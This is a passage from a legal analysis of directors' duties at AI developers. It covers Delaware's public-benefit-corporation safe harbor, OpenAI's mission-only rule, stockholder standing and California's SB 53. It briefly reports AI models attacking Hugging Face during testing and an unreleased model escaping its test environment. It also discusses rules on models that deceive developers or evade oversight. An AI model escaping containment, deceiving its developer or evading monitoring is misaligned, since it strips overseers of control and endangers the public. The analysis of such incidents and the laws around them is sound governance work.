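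The Foundation could fix much of the problem by letting Kolter and Christiano decide the most serious safety questions by themselves. Aprill and Horwitz note that recusal may be impossible when most of a board has the same conflict, but a committee avoids this. Delaware's 2025 revision of its conflict statute requires such a committee to have at least two disinterested directors if most of the board is conflicted, and a court might well apply the same rule to a charity. The Foundation has had two directors who might qualify only since September. If they approved a release after studying it properly, a plaintiff would find the decision very hard to challenge.

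The overlap between the two boards may also hurt the directors in court. If OpenAI Group's board hears about a broken safeguard, nine of the Foundation's directors hear about it too, and they would find it hard to argue that the charity wasn't told.

### Who can sue and what a court can order

The attorney general is the main person who can sue a charity's directors for straying from its purpose. In the Kirby case, Delaware's attorney general complained that this left the public dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court replied that state law makes this oversight his job, and that if he doesn't challenge a conflicted transaction, he effectively approves it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

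Aprill and Horwitz note that attorneys general may lack the resources to enforce the law, and that they tend to pursue self-dealing, perhaps because it is much easier to identify and prosecute than other kinds of disloyalty. An attorney general might therefore be more likely to challenge a contract like the one with Cerebras than a decision to release a model.

Directors can sue as well. Three trustees brought the case about the California osteopathic college, and the Kirby siblings could sue even after Fred had removed them. The court let the siblings complain only of harm to the foundation or its beneficiaries and of personal gain by Fred or his family. Kolter or Christiano could probably bring a similar case against the other Foundation directors. California's charity statute also lets officers sue, and lets the attorney general authorize a private person to sue. People who merely work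 for a charity or benefit from it usually can't. The hospital's surgeons couldn't, and students who sue their universities over investments have the same problem.

A court can forbid an action, cancel a transaction, remove directors or make them repay the charity's losses. Any damages would go to the Foundation, not to people whom a model had harmed. In the Kirby case, the attorney general asked for enough new independent directors to outvote the family, and for those directors to review the share swap. The court found it strange that he wanted to leave supposedly disloyal directors in office. A similar request would suit an AI case rather well, though, because a judge who feels unable to decide whether a model is safe could still order the Foundation to give the decision to directors without a conflict of interest.

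Such an order would have to come quickly, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The memorandum with California's attorney general doesn't require OpenAI to warn him before each release, so he may not know to go to court unless a director tells him.

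## Delaware's balancing rule and safe harbor for public benefit corporations

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation must serve a single charitable purpose, while the directors of OpenAI Group and Anthropic, the companies that release the models, usually have to balance three interests. Delaware law gives the companies' directors wide discretion to choose among the three, and in July 2026 a judge ruled for the first time on the extent of that discretion.

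### The three parts of section 365

The balancing rule and safe harbor are in section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, part of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Section 365(a) requires directors to run the company "in a manner that balances" the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. It doesn't set weights for these interests, so a board that gave most of the weight to stockholders could still say it was balancing. For Anthropic the last two interests largely overlap, because its public benefit is the long-term benefit of humanity, which includes everyone its models affect, but this doesn't give safety twice the weight of stockholders' financial interests.

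Under Section 365(b), a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If somebody used a company's AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital couldn't sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight, though it might be able to sue the company under ordinary tort law. The directors must consider the hospital's interests, but they owe that duty to the corporation and its stockholders.

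The same subsection contains the balancing safe harbor. When a decision involves the balancing duty, directors count as having satisfied their fiduciary duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) calls this a statutory business judgment rule.

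The one difference in wording is that the ordinary business judgment rule requires good faith, which section 365(b) doesn't mention. A well-informed director with no financial conflict might still vote for a release that they privately consider indefensible, but a court would be unlikely to protect them. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2014 that the safe harbor covers a board's "good faith balancing", and a court would probably read the statute the same way.

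Under Section 365(c), if directors without a conflict of interest fail to meet the balancing requirement, that failure doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether they must pay damages or whether the company may cover their legal costs. So if the company's certificate excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness, they would owe no damages even if they had never considered the public benefit. A court could still order them to act differently.

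A company can reverse this rule in its certificate, so a developer that wanted its directors to face damages for ignoring its mission could arrange that by adding one sentence. Before 2020, the protection applied only if a company wrote it into its certificate.

Section 365(c) also provides that owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary company. Without this rule, most directors of a successful AI developer would have a conflict whenever safety cost money.

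### The rescue of a student lender

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts said almost nothing about the duties of PBC directors for the next 13 years, and the company in the first ruling wasn't listed. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed their shares or plan to. Ortutay points out that those already listed, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than Anthropic.

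MPower Financing lends to international students. Its loan terms required it to have at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had failed to raise money from investors. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to help. They already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its stock. The day before the deadline, they raised their offer to $20 million and added a right to convert the old debt into shares at $2.04 each. Investors had valued the shares at $15.50 in 2021. Conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company and cut everyone else's stake from 74.5% to 15%.

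MPower's board appointed a committee of three directors with no ties to the funds. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and it gave other bidders nine days to make offers. The adviser rebuffed a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million. The chief executive and the company's lawyer had recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock asked for one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a vote, at a slightly better price of $2.25 a share. In August, stockholders with nearly 30% of the company sued the committee for breach of duty and the funds for aiding the breach.

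In an ordinary company, this deal would have fallen under *Revlon*, a 1986 ruling that directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. Nathan Cook, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, held in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026) that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict their duty to balance. They may therefore turn down the highest bidder for the sake of the PBC's mission. Stavros Gadinis thought Twitter's directors could not do this when Elon Musk made his offer.

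*Revlon* also affects how closely a judge reviews a sale. Courts apply "enhanced scrutiny", asking whether the directors acted within a range of reasonableness, because a sale can distort even honest directors' judgment. Cook thought a version of this, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, might still apply to PBCs. He suggested that courts would ask whether the directors had balanced the three interests reasonably. He didn't decide whether it applied, because the stockholders hadn't pleaded enough to overcome the safe harbor, but he added that they would almost certainly have lost under enhanced scrutiny too.

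This open question probably matters little for an ordinary model release. Delaware courts use enhanced scrutiny when the situation can subtly distort directors' judgment and their decision also intrudes on something that belongs to the stockholders, such as their votes. Racing to keep up with competitors may well distort a board's judgment, but releasing a model doesn't interfere with anyone's rights as a stockholder. The question would matter if an AI developer sold control to a company with a much weaker safety framework.

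### What the stockholders failed to plead

The case ended before either side had to produce evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, and a plaintiff needs only a plausible claim. Even so, Cook put the burden on the stockholders to plead facts suggesting that the committee was outside the safe harbor. They had already conceded that its members were disinterested. They also conceded that they could not show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness.

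The stockholders' complaint was about price and alleged that the adviser should have approached more potential investors. In a later brief, they argued for the first time that the committee had not balanced anything. Cook rejected this argument because it wasn't in the complaint and they had no facts to support it. When the stockholders said they lacked the records to prove it, he replied that they could have demanded the company's books under section 220 of the corporation law before they sued, and had not tried.

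One passage could make a claim about safety harder to plead. Cook reasoned that PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests, so a plaintiff who calls them uninformed must plead facts "as to the three interests". In *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, the law firm Sidley takes this to mean that the plaintiff must show a failure on all three.

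If Sidley's reading is right, a board that carefully studied its revenue forecasts but never asked whether the model was dangerous would still be in the safe harbor. The legislature can't have intended that. It would make more sense to require directors to be informed about each interest, so that stockholders could sue over ignorance of any one. But Sidley's reading fits the result in MPower better, since the stockholders there lost partly because they complained about only one interest.

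A careful plaintiff can avoid the problem by pleading that the board was uninformed about all three interests. A board that never asked about the danger knew too little about the people the model might hurt, the model's effect on humanity, and the lawsuits and lost customers that could cost the stockholders money.

### Whether a dangerous release is waste

The safe harbor doesn't protect a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Cook treated this as a question of waste, and to commit waste a company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower got cash it badly needed, so the deal was not waste, however harsh its terms.

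The waste test doesn't suit AI releases, because waste is about bad bargains and a developer gets paid for releasing a model. A release could lead to thousands of deaths without wasting the company's assets. For example, directors might seek revenue by releasing, without safeguards, a model that gives a novice real help in making a pandemic virus. If waste is the only limit, the safe harbor would protect them as long as they were informed and disinterested.

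A plaintiff would have a decent answer, because section 365(b) doesn't contain the word "waste". Its test is what a person of sound judgment would approve, and in a PBC that person has to weigh three interests, not just what the company received. Cook wrote only that the question "sounds in waste", and the MPower stockholders had not argued the point. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, describes the safe harbor as protecting boards that act "with a rational purpose". All three are partners at a law firm that represents Anthropic, so they have no reason to describe the protection too narrowly. A judge could much more easily call the pandemic release irrational than call it a gift of the company's assets.

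The safe harbor can also protect people who aren't directors. Cook dismissed the claim against the two funds because directors who have satisfied their duties have committed no breach that others could aid. Delaware's other protections for directors limit only the remedies against them, so an outsider who aided a breach may still be liable. If a large investor pressed an AI developer's board to skip a test, and the board's decision was within the safe harbor, the stockholders couldn't sue the investor for aiding a breach either.

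All this comes from one trial judge, and the Delaware Supreme Court could read section 365 differently.

### A board that debates and a board that hears nothing

Suppose a PBC's safety framework requires the company to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the company releases the model without running the test.

In one version, the safety team tells the directors that the test would take another month. The directors question the safety and sales teams and read the results of earlier tests. They discuss what a delay would cost, whom the model might hurt and how much good it would do, and then vote to release it. The minutes record the whole discussion.

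The safe harbor very likely protects these directors. They broke the framework, but section 365(b) doesn't make protection depend on following company policy. They needed to consider all three interests, and they have a record proving that they did. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to keep this kind of record.

The plaintiff's best argument is that the directors weren't informed. Under Delaware law, directors should gather all material information reasonably available to them, and the result of a test the company had promised to run was material and would have been available within a month. A plaintiff can therefore attack a skipped test more easily than a missing safeguard, which doesn't leave the board less informed. The argument would still probably fail under the gross negligence standard, because directors aren't reckless if they know what information they lack and have a reason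 to proceed without it.

In the other version, an engineer drops the test to meet a deadline and nobody tells the board. If the directors voted on the release, they did so without knowing an important fact. Delaware lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a board that received a convincing but false assurance would probably be protected. A board that approved the model without asking about testing would be much more exposed to liability.

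If the directors never voted on the release, the safe harbor doesn't help them, because it protects only decisions. The stockholders would then bring an oversight claim like those against Blue Bell and Boeing.

Section 365(c) should not excuse the directors from monitoring public safety. They might argue that neglecting it is at most a failure to balance, which can't be bad faith if they had no conflict of interest. But the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, and Boeing had to monitor their companies' central risks even though these were ordinary companies whose directors had no duty to balance. If section 365(c) removed that obligation, a company that had promised to benefit humanity would owe less attention to safety than an ordinary company.

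The safe harbor also protects directors who choose caution. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models 11 days after its shares began trading. A stockholder who challenged the pause as too expensive would have to prove that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have agreed with them, and any of these would be hard to prove. The stockholder also could not claim to be surprised, because Anthropic told investors on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance their financial interests against other interests, and it referred them to a section on the risks of its "novel" governance structure.

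Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The safe harbor allows directors to accept that cost but does not require them to.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI Group is also a PBC, but the mission-only rule in its certificate replaces the balancing duty for "safety and security issues". Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, directors deciding these issues may not consider the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" besides the mission. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

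Read strictly, the rule excludes two of the three interests in section 365(a). These are the stockholders' financial interests and, as an "other interest", the interests of the people OpenAI's conduct affects. In practice, the rule excludes only the stockholders' financial interests, because a mission to benefit all of humanity already covers the people OpenAI affects.

The rule applies to *issues*, and a single product launch can raise a safety issue along with several commercial ones. The natural way to comply is for the board to decide first whether the model is safe enough to release, considering only the mission. It could then weigh all three interests when it sets the price.

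OpenAI has not publicly defined what counts as a safety issue, but it would struggle to keep a risky release outside the rule. The memorandum expressly includes every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role, and the committee reviews major releases. The Delaware attorney general's announcement, published by Delaware News (2025), also extends the rule to issues about OpenAI's "technology".

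#### Whether the safe harbor still applies

No court has decided whether the safe harbor for balancing decisions applies to a question on which the certificate forbids balancing. There are good arguments on both sides.

The argument against coverage starts from section 365(b), which protects "a decision implicating the balance requirement". If directors may consider only one interest, they have nothing to balance. The purpose of the safe harbor supports the same conclusion, because directors who serve three interests need protection from the charge that they favored the wrong one, which can't be made against directors who serve only one. The memorandum also describes the mission-only rule as consistent with section 141(a), which lets a certificate change how a board runs a company, and doesn't mention section 365.

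On this view, the ordinary business judgment rule still protects OpenAI Group's directors when they act on an honest and informed opinion about what the mission requires. It would not protect them if they deliberately considered the share price, because the certificate forbids that, and knowingly violating the certificate is a form of bad faith.

The argument for coverage is that a certificate can't repeal a statute. Section 365(a) applies to everything a PBC's board does, and a release plainly affects all three interests, whatever directors must consider under the certificate. The mission-only rule can be read as an instruction to put all the weight on one side when balancing those interests on safety. The legislature let a certificate override part of section 365(c) but included no similar exception in section 365(b), which suggests that a company can't give up the safe harbor.

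Even then, the safe harbor would cover only fiduciary duties. A certificate is also a contract between a company and its stockholders, so the Foundation could ask a court to enforce the mission-only rule without accusing any director of disloyalty.

The argument against applying the safe harbor is stronger. If it applied, directors could let the share price influence a safety decision, in breach of the certificate, and still be treated as satisfying their duties to the company. The attorneys general are unlikely to have bargained for a rule that weak.

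The argument that every decision must balance all three interests also carries a risk for OpenAI, because an investor could use it to claim that the mission-only rule is itself invalid. That claim should fail, because section 365(a) requires a board to manage the company's "business and affairs" in a balanced manner and does not expressly require each decision to be a compromise. A company that puts its mission first on safety and weighs everything else in the usual way can fairly claim to meet this standard.

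The standard legal advice for PBC boards is to record in the minutes that directors discussed the revenue from a release alongside its dangers. Such minutes help protect Anthropic's directors. But if OpenAI Group's directors discussed revenue while deciding whether a model was safe, the same minutes would be evidence that they had broken the mission-only rule.

### Which stockholders can sue

Under section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so $2 million is enough when the company is worth more than $100 million.

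Listing makes an enormous difference for a very large company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to have about 13.1 billion shares outstanding after its offering, which would value the company at about $916 billion at $70 a share, the bottom of the range. The table uses the top of the range for Anthropic. The figure for OpenAI Group assumes the Foundation's 26% stake is worth $200 billion.

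| Company | What the plaintiffs must own | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A private PBC worth $900 billion | 2% of the shares | $18 billion |
| OpenAI Group, still private | 2% of the shares | About $15 billion |
| Anthropic, listed, at $78 a share | About 25,600 shares, or 0.0002% | $2 million |

Only a few investors could meet the threshold to sue at OpenAI Group. Microsoft could, with 27%, but it seems very unlikely to sue because OpenAI released a product too soon. The Foundation could also sue, but has less need to because it can replace the directors. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. After that, $2 million of stock would be enough there too.

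Section 367 bases the threshold for suing on shares owned rather than voting power. The Anthropic founders therefore can't use their 50.1% of the vote to block a suit, and Amazon and Google can bring one even though their shares have almost no votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's single share is far below the threshold, but the trust could perhaps join a suit with other stockholders because the statute adds the plaintiffs' holdings together.

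The attorneys general are not stockholders, so they cannot enforce the balancing duty under section 367. They could use charity law to press the Foundation to act, but could not bring the Foundation's stockholder claim themselves.

The 2% threshold applies only to suits "to enforce the balancing requirement". A stockholder with a single share could still bring an oversight claim, because the duty to monitor a central risk doesn't come from section 365(a). The same should be true of a claim that OpenAI Group's directors broke the mission-only rule. The safe harbor and the 2% threshold therefore protect directors when a safety question involves balancing, but not otherwise.

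A stockholder who meets the threshold still faces other obstacles. Most of these suits would be derivative, meaning the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The plaintiff must normally have owned stock when the board made the decision, so an activist couldn't buy $2 million of Anthropic shares after a dangerous release and sue over it. The plaintiff must also first ask the board to bring the case, or show that asking would be pointless.

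Few ordinary investors will want to sue over a release that makes them money. The more likely plaintiffs are people who bought or kept their shares partly because of the company's mission, such as employees, foundations and campaigners. At a listed developer, 80 such shareholders with $25,000 of stock each would hold enough to sue.

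## When a statute makes the framework binding

Delaware law treats directors who knowingly break the law as disloyal, whatever they hoped to achieve. A stockholder who can prove such a violation doesn't need to show that the directors balanced interests badly or neglected the mission. This rule had little to do with safety frameworks when they were only company policies, but since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A director who knowingly lets the company break its framework may therefore be disloyal even if the framework isn't part of the company's mission.

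### Directors can't choose to break the law

In April 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 miners. Federal regulators had issued 10,653 safety citations and orders against Massey in 2009, and the company had earlier pleaded guilty to willfully violating mine safety laws. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, publicly ridiculed the idea that politicians cared more about miners' safety than the company did. Stockholders sued the directors for letting the safety violations continue.

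In 2011 Massey's stockholders asked a Delaware court to block its sale to a competitor, arguing that the price left out the value of their claims against the directors. Leo Strine, then a trial judge, let the sale go ahead, but he thought those claims were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. A corporation may pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, so directors can't be loyal to it while knowingly making it break the law for profit. They can lobby to change a law they dislike, but they must try in good faith to obey it until it changes.

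The same reasoning applies to illegal acts done for a good cause, because the objection is to the means. A director can't skip a legally required test, even if they sincerely believe that skipping it will save lives.

The court dismissed the claims against Massey's directors before trial because stockholders who give up their shares in a merger lose the right to sue on the company's behalf, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017). The rule itself still isn't in much doubt, since Strine relied on earlier decisions, including one about bribing officials to get permits.

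### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic both qualify. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the central provision, which requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

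The framework has to address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using models internally, but the developer decides what to promise about each. The developer must also:

- review the framework at least once a year;
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of what else it did to follow the framework, by the time it releases a new model;
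- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

Under the act, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in full as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. That limit doesn't stop a stockholder from suing the directors, because the stockholder would be enforcing Delaware's duty of loyalty, and the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

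The fine alone is a weak deterrent. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. But the Massey rule also prevents directors from treating the fine as a fee for skipping a test.

### Other states and the federal government

New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Delaware's rule also covers violations of other governments' laws (Massey's violations were mostly of federal law), so a director would face the same problem for knowingly breaking the RAISE Act.

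Congress could close this route. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. As Gallagher notes, it did not propose replacing them with a federal duty to have a safety framework. The recommendation has no legal force, and in November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still offered California advice on implementing SB 53. If Congress did act, later breaches of a framework would no longer be illegal under state law, and a plaintiff would again have to argue about the mission.

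### Which framework the law binds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks, and the better-known one may not be the binding one. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, and it wrote the second to satisfy laws such as SB 53. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the newer Anthropic document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If the duty to comply covers only that document, Anthropic could skip a test promised in the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching the duty.

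The attorney general could reasonably respond that both older policies also count as frameworks, since they fit the act's definition of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But the act requires only "a" framework and leaves its design to the developer, so a court might well accept the one the developer wrote to comply with the act.

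Older voluntary policies still have some legal force. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could violate the act even if it complied with its binding framework.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that, according to the group, this rating also triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear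 to have put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and explained its reading in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that settles an ambiguity in its own favor on launch day invites suspicion. After the Hugging Face attack in July, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026).

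In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assesses each new model for four risks (cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigns each risk a tier from one to three. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and it had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project answered that those evaluations don't assess loss of control.

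The September complaint would be easier to prove than the February one because it depends less on interpretation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have followed the framework and still broken the separate duty to publish a summary of its results. OpenAI could argue that its other evaluations amounted to assigning the tiers, but that would be difficult to argue for a risk those evaluations don't cover.

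The group has also criticized Google, which has no public benefit in its certificate. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 feature, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model and later said it had done additional ones. If Google broke its framework and its directors knew, the directors could face the same disloyalty claim as those of a company with a mission.

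California has not announced a penalty under SB 53 for any of this. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and in September it said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws. The first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

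### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting rules

California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported any of these from the attack.

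The fourth requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. The question is closer than the state's answer suggests, because a test of hacking ability isn't obviously a test designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, rather than just found a flaw in a badly built test environment.

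The duty to publish risk assessments didn't apply either, because it starts when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, and these were experimental models. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside both the act's disclosure rules and its enforcement rules. That is probably too broad, because the duty to comply with the framework has no exception for unreleased models, and the framework must cover internal use, including models that evade oversight. If OpenAI broke a promise in its binding framework about containing or monitoring models during tests, it violated SB 53 even though it had no incident to report.

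In August OpenAI asked California to extend the act to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents. This would be an improvement, since the public currently depends on developers to disclose such incidents voluntarily.

### What the directors must know

A company can violate SB 53 by accident, because the act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith doesn't cover failing to follow the framework. An accidental violation wouldn't make the directors disloyal, however. Strine said that Massey's stockholders would have to prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duties, partly because the company's certificate excused them from paying damages even for gross negligence.

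He could infer knowledge early in the case because Massey had a record of guilty pleas and thousands of citations. OpenAI's directors have seen a watchdog's accusations and the company's denials. A director who asks the company's lawyers about those accusations and honestly accepts their answer isn't knowingly breaking the law, even if the lawyers are wrong. If California won a penalty and OpenAI then skipped the same step for its next model, the directors would look much more like Massey's, who left Blankenship in charge as the violations mounted.

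SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to remain unaware of violations. Large developers must let employees who manage the risk of critical incidents report violations anonymously. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any director the report accuses.

### Whether vague wording defeats the claim

Ambiguity in the framework protects directors better than it protects the company. In a suit for a penalty, a judge would decide what the framework meant, and the act calls for a liberal reading of its own terms. OpenAI could argue that fining a company under a rule with two reasonable meanings is unfair, but having written the rule weakens its objection. But a director who honestly relied on one of those meanings didn't knowingly break the law. To prove a knowing violation, the plaintiff would need evidence such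 as internal messages showing that everyone thought the safeguard was mandatory until it threatened the launch date.

Some frameworks are so loose that they are hard to breach. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Almost any decision would comply with a hypothetical framework that promised only the safeguards the developer "considers appropriate".

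### Amending the framework first

Developers can mostly avoid violating the statute by changing their framework before they act against it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law lets companies adopt a plan of their choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

Suppose a framework requires a month-long test for biological risk. The board deletes that requirement on June 1, the company releases the model on June 2, and it publishes the change and a justification on June 30. Read literally, SB 53 allows this. The 30-day period suggests that a change can take effect before it is published, though a judge might object that a secret amendment can't replace a framework the developer has to publish. The company would still have to summarize its risk assessments when it released the model, so it would be hard to hide the missing test.

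If the board deleted the requirement on June 10, after the release, that would not undo the violation. OpenAI's explanation of its misalignment safeguards is harder to classify because OpenAI published it with the model and presented it as the rule's original meaning, not a change.

Amending the framework removes the illegality but doesn't settle whether the new rule is consistent with the mission. It also leaves a written justification that a plaintiff can compare with the company's stated purpose.

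### Whether the safe harbor protects a knowing violation

Section 365(b), the balancing safe harbor for PBC directors, doesn't mention obeying the law. An informed director with no conflict of interest might decide that a very useful model is worth a $1 million fine, and then claim the safe harbor's protection because some sensible people would agree.

A court would almost certainly reject that claim. The safe harbor covers balancing, and a PBC, like any Delaware corporation, can choose only among lawful options. No court has yet ruled on a PBC that deliberately broke a statute. As with an oversight claim, the 2% ownership threshold shouldn't apply.

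OpenAI Group's mission-only rule wouldn't protect its directors either, even if they sincerely thought the mission required an illegal release. The Foundation's directors have no safe harbor, and a charity, too, may not pursue its purpose by illegal means.

Damages might still be small. An expert for Massey's stockholders estimated the company's losses at $900 million to $1.4 billion, but Strine pointed out that this was the cost of the whole disaster, not the value of the claims against the directors. If a developer illegally skipped a test and the model turned out to be harmless, the company might lose only the fine and its legal costs. A stockholder would then have more reason to seek a court order requiring the test before the next release.

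## The argument that competition justifies a risky release

Directors who release a model in breach of their safety framework will need a reason, and the most likely one is competition. They can argue that humanity would be worse off if a less careful developer got ahead. This is an argument about the mission, not about money, so even directors who may consider only the mission could use it. It has four steps:

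1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever this developer does.
2. The outcome will be better if a careful developer is at the front.
3. This careful developer can't stay at the front without releasing this model.
4. So the release serves the mission, even though it breaks the framework.

Anthropic has long used the first two steps to explain why it exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make the whole industry safer. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the company's trust, come close to the third step when they write that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it is also "a leader in technical development and commercialization". None of this commits Anthropic to the fourth step. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called building AI too fast "reckless".

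### Whether someone else would build it anyway

To rely on this defense, the directors have to believe that if they held this model back, a competitor would soon release one about as dangerous, with no better safeguards. Otherwise their own release creates a danger that people would have avoided or faced later, even though somebody will almost certainly build powerful AI eventually.

AI companies sometimes slow down despite competition. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and later said this had hurt it competitively (*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI,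 xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

The directors could fairly answer that agreeing in public is easy and that OpenAI stopped only after things had gone wrong. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. A board can reasonably believe that a competitor will not slow down, but it should have a particular competitor and a rough date in mind.

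The English ruling on private schools suggests that a developer would still be responsible for its own part in a shared harm, such as helping somebody make a virus, even if it correctly predicted that a competitor's model could give the same help a month later.

### Whether the careful developer has to lead

Amodei wants to lead mainly because of what he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leader and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

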